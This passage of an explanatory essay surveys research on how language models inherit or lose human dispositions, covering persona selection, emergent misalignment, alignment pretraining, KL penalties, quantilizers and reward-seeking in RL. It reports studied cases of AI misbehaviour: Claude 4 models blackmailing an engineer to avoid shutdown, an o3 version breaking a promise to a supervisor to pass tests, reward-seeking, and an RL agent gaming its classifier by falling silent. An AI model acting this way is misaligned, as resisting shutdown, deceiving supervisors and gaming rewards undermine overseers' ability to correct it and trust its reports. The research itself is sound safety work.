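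In the Atari game Seaquest, Decision Transformer could exceed the best score in its training data when asked for a high enough score. It is less clear why this worked, and the results on other tasks are less encouraging.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with a simpler method, RvS, on a simulated walking robot. When most of the training records had low scores, RvS did better as the requested score rose towards the best in the data, but its performance collapsed when the request went higher. Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the impossible request, because its design lets the network attend to the robot's state and disregard the requested score. When they combined the two inputs so that the network could not ignore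 either, its performance collapsed as RvS's had.

Other results also suggest that models can ignore requests. In the navigation tasks of *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), RvS fell back on the typical behaviour in its data when the requested return was out of range. It succeeded only when that behaviour happened to lead somewhere useful. According to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), agents of this kind still often underuse the requested return.

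If a language model ignored a request for superhuman wisdom, it would go on writing like the people in its data, with their dispositions but no extra ability. If it couldn't ignore the request and collapsed instead, its training would no longer determine what it did, including whether it kept those dispositions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about returns far above anything in the data, where the training objective doesn't constrain the behaviour.

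The survey also describes a problem that can arise even when the requested result is in the data. Suppose one option always pays 50, and another pays 100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. An agent asked for 100 will choose the gamble, because only the gamble ever paid 100, and it will earn 5 on average. Asking for 100 therefore selects for luck rather than skill. Asking a language model for a spectacular discovery could have a similar effect, since careful scientists, reckless ones who were lucky, and frauds all write text announcing spectacular discoveries.

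### Models that have read nothing recent

Nobody can compare a portrayal of a superintelligence with the real thing. Researchers can get around this by training a model only on old text, because people know what came later. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model entirely on Victorian writing from 1800 to 1875 and asked it about modern inventions. The model explained them by analogy with things Victorian writers knew, and described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". This description sounds Victorian but wouldn't help anyone build a computer. As with the film genius, the model used a familiar style to describe something it had no examples of.

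*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested whether modern models can write like people from the past, and found no evidence that prompting alone gives convincing results. Fine-tuning a commercial model on about 200 passages from the period brought the style closer, though readers could still tell the difference. But readers aren't always reliable judges. Grigorian and Yaghoobian tested two humanities scholars, and both mistook about 40% of the genuine Victorian excerpts for machine output. If experts have this much trouble with a period that left millions of pages, we shouldn't give much weight to their impression that a model sounds superintelligent.

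Larger historical models would allow a more demanding test. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters and a training cut-off in 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes another, Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern text-recognition models to digitise the pages, because these can insert recent facts. Someone could ask Talkie to work out nuclear fission, which scientists discovered in 1938. A correct answer would be good evidence that a model can go beyond all its authors, as long as no later text had slipped into the training data. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because it is still unclear whether models limited to old text can reason as well as those trained on the modern web.

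## Which characters a model draws on when it knows it is a powerful AI

Most users talk to a model as an assistant rather than asking it to write as a superior mind, and post-training teaches the model that this assistant is an AI. If the model bases the assistant's behavior on what people have written about AIs, its sources include stories about dangerous AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, which are among the most famous in fiction.

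### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out the theory behind this worry in February 2026. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate a great many characters, and post-training narrows down which of them the assistant is. Each training example counts as evidence. If the user's message is x and the reply is y, characters who would plausibly answer x with y gain weight and the others lose it:

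P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

The outcome is still a range of possible characters, so a conversation can narrow it further or shift it.

This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Suppose a model starts by assigning a 99% probability to the assistant being well-meaning and 1% to it being malicious. If a well-meaning assistant would write insecure code one time in a thousand and a malicious one half the time, a single example of insecure code shifts the odds from 99 to 1 for the well-meaning assistant to about 5 to 1 for the malicious one. Real training is more gradual than this invented example, but it would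 also make the malicious character's other traits more likely to appear.

If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, so the example would be no evidence about which one the assistant is. Researchers call adding such a request inoculation prompting, and they find that training on the same code then no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. This is probably their best evidence, because the code is identical in both cases and only what it implies about its author differs.

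A model trained to use archaic names for birds may also say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. Another model, trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film, behaves like the murderous one of the first film when told the year is 1984.

The change of character is rarely complete. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, so most answers were still acceptable. The researchers then shifted the network's internal numbers in the direction that had represented honesty before fine-tuning, which lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%. The model had apparently kept its concept of honesty while acting on it less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,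 that the damage varied from question to question. The network's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards, as one would expect if the bad character was already available.

Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that controls emergent misalignment. The feature is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another study found that models represent the assistant close to helpful human professionals, along an axis that already exists in the base model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes can read emotions from base models as accurately as from post-trained ones. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from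 pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make them overrepresented among the features researchers find.

Some of the inherited characters are AIs. Features representing Amazon's Alexa and computer-controlled characters in video games are often active while a model talks to a user. Marks and colleagues also consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded Claude Opus 4's secret goal of making paperclips. They report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express the same goal.

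### From operating system to masked shoggoth

Marks and colleagues lay out a range of views on whether the network that simulates the assistant character also has aims of its own. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the characters inside it want anything. On this view, making an AI safe comes down to giving the assistant a good character. At the other end is the masked shoggoth, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction. On this view, the network has alien goals, plays the assistant for its own reasons, and could drop the role in an extreme situation.

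The router falls between them. It is a simple mechanism, which post-training might create, for choosing which character to play. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know who won, but the user is still misled. Every character a model plays could therefore keep human-like honesty without the whole system being honest.

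In the coin-flip test from the first section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome it preferred, but its base model did not. The unfinished sentence was part of the user's message, not the assistant's, so a pure simulator should have predicted a fair coin. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. A third possibility is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant prefers.

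Two other observations support opposite conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when given a document that begins with instructions for making anthrax, even without any sign of a conversation. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model would. A shoggoth with firm goals of its own would presumably show them more often outside conversations. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations favour any of the views by much.

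Marks and colleagues give two general reasons to expect that characters account for most of an assistant's behaviour. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has, and adapting an existing character is simpler than building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Both reasons could weaken. A much larger post-training phase has more opportunity to create something new, and a human-like character may be little help to a model that has to interpret industrial sensors or genomic data. They saw no such weakening during 2025, but they think the theory could plausibly become much less useful.

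### Superhuman characters in human writing

If the theory holds, it matters whether human writing contains any superhuman agents who behave well. It contains many invented ones. Many religions describe a merciful god, and a model's training data will include their scriptures and centuries of commentary. But these texts seldom show how a god reaches a decision. In the Book of Job, God answers Job's complaints with a long speech about the creation of the world and never tells him why he suffered. A reader can learn from this how to trust a superior being, but not much about how such a being should act. Gods are also accountable to nobody, which makes them doubtful examples for an AI that people may need to correct.

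Angels are more promising in that respect, because most of them deliver messages and carry out instructions. Satan is the best-known exception, with plans of his own. Some fiction is closer still to a powerful AI's situation. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vastly superhuman AIs called Minds look after a human civilisation, mostly kindly. But the Minds are firmly in charge, so the novels offer more examples of kindness than of accepting human control.

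Powerful institutions have a real history. A central bank affects millions of people in ways no individual could, and many central banks have stayed within their legal limits for decades. But a central bank consists of people who watch one another, and a legislature can change its mandate. Its good conduct may be due more to these checks than to anyone's character, and learning to write like a central banker wouldn't make a model subject to them.

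Human writing lacks a detailed, real record of a single agent, far more capable than people, that made hard decisions well. How much this matters depends on the disposition. A novelist of ordinary intelligence can write a convincing scene in which an AI admits a mistake or lets its engineers switch it off, but can't show the right decision in a case that no human understands. Invented examples should therefore convey good motives better than good judgement.

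The assistant can also learn from characters who aren't AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then did the same in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. In another experiment, the adviser in the stories always gave good help with spreadsheets, but the adviser's body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. The model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time after training on stories where the adviser seemed to like the work, and 16% of the time after training on stories where the adviser seemed to dislike it.

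The assistant copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant later talked about bees in about half of its test conversations and about crows in about a tenth. It also copied characters with a mug or sweatshirt from an elite university more than twice as often as characters with one from a less prestigious university, although nobody had trained it to think of itself as an elite university graduate. In preliminary experiments, traits did not transfer significantly more from AI characters than from human ones. In these experiments, a character's conduct seems to matter more than whether the character is an AI.

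These findings complicate the persona selection model. Stories about other people provide no direct evidence about who the assistant is, and probably no one in the pretraining text responded to instructions by talking about bees. Training can evidently add a new habit to a familiar type of character, as well as choose among existing characters. So a model could keep the manner of a helpful professional while acquiring behaviour no such person ever had.

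### Writing better role models

Developers can try to fill the gap by writing the missing examples themselves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this from the start of training in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text (midtraining). The first version received ordinary text. The second received text with most discussion of AI removed (about 9% of the pretraining text). The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs in high-stakes situations did the wrong thing for one version and the right thing for the other.

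Each test question described a situation and offered the AI two actions, one of which would help it gain power, survive or protect its goals at people's expense. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action.

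| Training text | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training, matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

In the last column, the prompt also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

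Ordinary writing about AI made the model behave worse on these questions, but adding good examples helped much more than removing that writing. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Training on such documents may also work more reliably for more capable models. A commenter on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objected that a model that had never encountered a badly behaved AI would work out reasons to misbehave once it was smart enough. A model trained on good answers to those reasons is at least better prepared for them.

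Oddly, the model trained with bad examples behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that knowing more about bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Timing also mattered. When they added the bad examples only at the very end of base-model training, the model chose the bad action 74% of the time before post-training and 43% of the time after it.

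Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but these helped far less than documents about the dangerous situations themselves. The successful documents came from the same questions as the main test, the models were small, and post-training included no RL, so it was unclear whether the approach would affect a more capable model doing real work.

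OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model similar to its o4-mini. Researchers trained copies on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents, then taught them to reason with RL on mathematics and code, without any safety training. The copies still differed in the expected direction on the original multiple-choice questions, though by less. In more realistic conversations, they mostly behaved alike, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average difference was not significant. The good documents did help, however, in a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone. The multiple-choice results may therefore have depended partly on how the model predicted an AI would act in a familiar kind of story.

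In Anthropic's blackmail test, an AI that manages a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the same engineer is having an affair. Claude 4 models often used the affair to blackmail the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) believe that the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports their explanation, because post-training had shaped the character of Claude specifically, not of AIs in general.

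Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. Some stories described the character's inner life, including how it set boundaries or handled self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These results seem to conflict with the failure of the rewritten novels, but Kutasov and colleagues used larger models, and their stories explained why the AI acted as it did.

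Their other experiments also suggest that the reasons matter. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. The gains from documents and stories lasted through further RL, but that RL also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

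*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that documents can change what a model learns from later examples. The researchers trained two models on identical conversations about liking some cheeses more than others. One model had previously read documents that explained these tastes as a preference for affordable things, and it came to prefer cheaper options in art and transport. The other had read that the tastes came from pro-American values, and its political opinions moved in that direction. Li and colleagues used the same method with documents about why an AI needn't cling to its own survival, followed by sample conversations. Harmful actions in tests like the blackmail scenario fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced harmful actions nearly as much.

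But later training can easily undo such lessons. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximising profit. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers replaced just 164 of the samples with decisions that favoured profit over the charter. The model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

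Baines and colleagues also taught a model all seven charter rules but gave it sample decisions for only five. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. Part of that gain came from worked examples in the documents, since it shrank when only descriptions remained. This weakens the hope that stories could prepare a model for superhuman situations, where nobody can write a reliable worked example. The ship task was artificial, and its training may differ from what AI companies do, but a small amount of conflicting evidence is hard to avoid in any large post-training programme.

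### A character without a human model

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's attempt to write down a suitable character for an AI. It describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and it lists several Claude models among the contributors. *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the constitution's explanation for using words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because it learned from human text. The constitution adds that encouraging "certain human-like qualities may be actively desirable".

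They do not want a copy of a person, though. thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* explains that Claude's position in society differs from any human's, and that people will need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable than people. Honesty therefore matters even more for Claude than for a human. Many good people tell white lies, as thezvi acknowledges, so a faithful imitation of a good person could be less honest than Claude should be.

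Other useful traits have almost no human precedent. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with shutdown or modification, coordinating with many copies of oneself, living without lasting memories, and being uncertain about one's own nature. They recommend adding examples to the training data, since few fictional characters have these traits, and they see the constitution partly as an attempt to create a new type of character that post-training can then bring out. But the further such a character departs from familiar people, the less we can use human experience to judge whether its traits fit together. People who feel no fear of death, for instance, are rare and often unusual in other ways. The constitution itself says that parts of it may turn out to be "deeply wrong", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

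Models may also learn about this character without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Learning from earlier AIs

New examples of AI behaviour also reach training data without anyone planning it, because people post their conversations with chatbots and journalists write about them. Marks and colleagues think this already influences the characters assistants play, and that some of the emotion in a new model's replies may imitate earlier models. They also suggest that successive generations could build up a shared idea of what an AI assistant is. Such an idea might keep future models recognisable in situations where human characters offer no guidance. It could also let each generation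 stay close to the last while moving a little further from people.

Some of the inheritance is deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write documents, conversations and replies, and to rank possible replies, all of which can help train later versions. The quality of the AI that writes the data therefore matters. For the conversations about ethical dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite each reply to match the constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%. They chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

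Training text also passes on bad examples. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail results, so those models could not have read about the test. Newer models may well have read that a real AI blackmailed an engineer in an experiment.

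## How far reinforcement learning moves a model from human behaviour

Unlike training on stories and sample conversations, reinforcement learning (RL) shapes a model through a score, which can favour behaviour that hardly any person would have shown. How much human-like behaviour the model keeps depends partly on which habits score well and partly on how far the developers let RL move it from its starting point.

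### The penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often limit how far training moves a model by adding a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π₀ is the base model and π is the model in training, the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the new model produces. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows when the new model often produces outputs that the base model rarely would. If the base model gives some output one time in a million, a model that always gives it has a divergence of about 14 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

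RL with this penalty looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the price of each nat in units of reward. The best solution has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The model π* maximises the objective because, for any model π, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π equals π*.

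Suppose a user asks something the model doesn't know. The base model admits this 99% of the time and bluffs 1% of the time, but a grader that mistakes the bluff for a real answer gives it a reward of 1 and the admission only 0.5. With the KL penalty weight β at 1, the optimal policy bluffs 1.6% of the time, so the human habit of admitting ignorance is almost intact. With β at 0.1 it bluffs 60% of the time, and at 0.05, 99.6%. Lowering the sampling temperature would have made the model more honest here, because that favours responses that are already common, whereas RL favours responses that score well, even if 99 people in 100 would have responded differently.

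However, if two outputs earn the same score, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model, no matter how small β is. For example, a program that checks proofs doesn't score courtesy, so under this formula a model that sends its proofs with a courteous message would continue to do so. Real training only approximates the formula, and a habit that the score ignores can still become more or less common if it correlates with something the score rewards.

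### A bound on harm, and where it runs out

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit harm more directly, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they would serve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. An AI that has to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by making people die of something else first. Hardly any human would try this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it even if it scored well.

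Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this selection can add. Keeping only the top fraction q of actions multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so expected harm can rise by at most the same factor, provided harm is never negative. An agent that picks from the top 10% of people's actions is therefore at most 10 times as harmful, on average, as those people, and the limit rises to 100 times for the top 1%.

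If people would cause a catastrophe in one case out of 100 million, a quantilizer with q at one in a million has at most a 1% chance of causing one. With q at one in a trillion, the upper limit is 10,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. A catastrophe could still be unlikely, since the limit assumes the worst case, in which all the catastrophic actions rank near the top, but the good record of the people in the data no longer guarantees that.

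A request for superhuman work pushes q lower. Suppose people would produce the wanted output one time in a trillion. With q at a safer one in a million, the quantilizer would produce that output at most one time in a million. To produce it reliably, q has to be about one in a trillion, where the guarantee no longer holds. MIRI reports that quantilizing is already optimal among strategies that keep to this kind of limit, so a cleverer way of selecting actions wouldn't help. Repeated choices also increase the risk, since an agent that picks from the top 10% at each of eight steps can multiply the chance of harm by 100 million.

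Superhuman work may not require any single improbable step, though. If a base model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 95% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is about 5 in 10²³. If RL raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, that chance becomes 37%, and no step has to look strange to a mathematician. This is the most hopeful picture of RL beyond human ability, because the model does familiar things far more reliably. Even so, the divergence from the base model over the whole proof is about 46 nats, and a KL penalty can't restrict that divergence to better mathematics.

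### Simple actions that an imitator can't rule out

Both safeguards also treat the base model as if it were the people it imitates. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can fail badly when the model only approximates them. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to things people do, but does much less to stop it giving a small probability to things people never do. RL can then find one of those things and make it common. The resulting model may have a small KL divergence from the base model but an infinite one from the people, because they give that behaviour zero probability.

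Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe. For any reward function, once any unprecedented event happens, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. The policy's divergence from the imitator is below a limit that depends on the length of the programs needed to describe the reward function, the event, and a number combining the target reward with the imitator's past predictions. The limit doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how much human data the imitator has.

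The proof pairs hypotheses about how a person behaves. For example, one might say that the person always tells the truth, and the other that the person tells the truth until a certain event first happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, both fit every observation equally well, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Suppose the second takes 20 more bits to write down, which is unrealistically few but keeps the arithmetic simple. The imitator then gives it at least about one millionth as much weight as the first. RL can switch the model to the second behaviour by adding about 14 nats to its divergence from the imitator, and the model can then maximise reward indefinitely with almost no further divergence.

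More data covers more simple events, but some always remain unseen. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A superhuman AI should encounter unprecedented events often, since much of its work would be new.

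The theorem assumes an ideal imitator, which nobody can build. It shows that a reward-maximising policy exists close to that imitator, but not that training would find it. The result is also worrying only if getting near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal.

An experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. An RL agent that started from the base model played a teacher talking to a student, whose lines came from the unmodified base model. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. When the researchers applied a fixed penalty for each nat of KL divergence from the base model, either a high-scoring strategy outweighed the penalty or the agent learned nothing, so they instead capped the divergence at 10 or 20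 nats for the whole conversation.

The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student soon falls silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Establishing this pattern used most of the agent's KL budget (its allowed divergence from the base model), and continuing it used very little. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

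A divergence of ten nats is enough to make certain something that the base model does one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within its allowed divergence from the base model, which imitates people, but moved further than that from real people. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, even though the divergence per word was smaller. The experiment had only a handful of runs and a crude reward, and falling silent is not a catastrophe. But the thousand-step proof needs 46 nats, more than four times what is enough for the switch to silence.

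One proposal is to train the model to stay close to a pessimistic imitator of a person instead of an ordinary one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put an action at 10%, 4% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. As long as the set includes the true description of the person, which is very likely under the theory, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it. The model is then guaranteed to be at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator.

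In theory the requests for help become rare, but nobody yet knows how to approximate the method in a large network. The method also limits ability, because an imitator that rules out anything people might never do will rule out brilliant new ideas along with dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues expect at best "decently-superhuman" performance.

### Why trained models often stay close to the base

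So far, RL's effects have mostly looked smaller than the theory allows. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined what RL changes inside eight language models under seven training algorithms. A network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Keeping only the dominant part of RL's changes to each table, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. That part also grew along an almost straight line during training, so extrapolating from an early stage kept more than 96% of the performance.

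A change that simple is unlikely to have given the model a wholly new mind. But a simple change to a model's internal numbers can still have a large effect on its behaviour, as Karvonen's skill vector did in the chess network. These measurements also concern reasoning scores rather than honesty or kindness.

RL also tends to stay close because it can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. (Adopting a character that the base model can already play is cheap for the same reason.) The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula for how much log-weight a behaviour gains from each batch of training:

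Δθ = κη × p × A

Here p is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how far those attempts score above average, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. If two behaviours score equally well, one that appears in 20% of attempts gains weight 20 times as fast as one that appears in 1%. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". Habits learned from human text therefore start RL with an advantage, and the better examples that developers add before RL could give other habits the same advantage.

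The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a model's state just before RL predicts its later alignment-relevant behaviour, but that RL can greatly change how common each behaviour is. Predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward.

The advantage can come from association alone. Suppose the attempts in which a model is curt with its user also happen to contain better code. The tests check only the code, but curtness will spread with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in an evolving population. The change in a trait's average level depends on its covariance with success. The KL formula has the same property, because as β falls and 1/β rises,

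rate of change of the average of s = Cov(r, s)

where s is how strongly an output displays the trait and r is its reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that had no place in the reward function still grew when they correlated with reward and shrank when the correlation was negative. A trait that no output displays has no covariance with anything, so it can't grow. For human-like dispositions, this means that RL doesn't have to target honesty in order to weaken it. It's enough that dishonest attempts score slightly better.

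### Reward-seeking

Reward-seeking, or trying to work out what the grader wants, probably helps on nearly every task. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind earns extra reward about 1% of the time, while reward-seeking can earn it throughout. More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis and illustrates it with a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Developers normally use variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, so encouraging reward-seeking would be an unwelcome side effect. Testing arguments like this requires measurements, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

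Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help will behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy might read that OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other copy would read the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

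gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Quotation marks make a good test because neither choice is better. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AIs behaved, so the model couldn't copy an AI's behaviour from the text. The method mostly gave the right answer on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party, but it did poorly on one trained to please users.

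They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, which used RL to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on, though the rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, so later stages weren't simply more obedient to anyone with a preference.

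The same method produced a more worrying result with honesty. In one test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, and the model can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It did so 9% of the time after reading documents in which these preferences were reversed. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would score well. The documents didn't make it dishonest, since it had broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of them. A test about falsifying official reports gave a similar pattern.

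In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as a striking example, the model recalled that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that an honest answer would still fail the automatic tests, made the promise and broke it. The model clearly still had the human concept of a promise, because it needed the concept to work out what the supervisor wanted to hear. RL seems to have weakened its tendency to keep promises. People game their performance targets too, so RL may have strengthened a human habit rather than created something alien. But few people would lie to a supervisor that consistently just to pass a test.

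The finding may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji, a pseudonymous forum writer, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.) This is a single attempt on a different model, and we can't tell from it whether the model's size, the training tasks or something else made the difference. But RL did affect Olmo in a related way. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of RL on the same data roughly doubled how often a version of the model remarked that someone might be testing it.

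It is also unclear how much of o3's reward-seeking survived its later training. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* who had studied the model's reasoning thought that later training had "definitely not completely undone" it, and said the biggest open question was how much of it that training had removed and how much it had only masked. Masking is plausible because a reward-seeking model that can tell what safety training rewards will behave that way, and training can't penalise a motive that always leads to the right answer.

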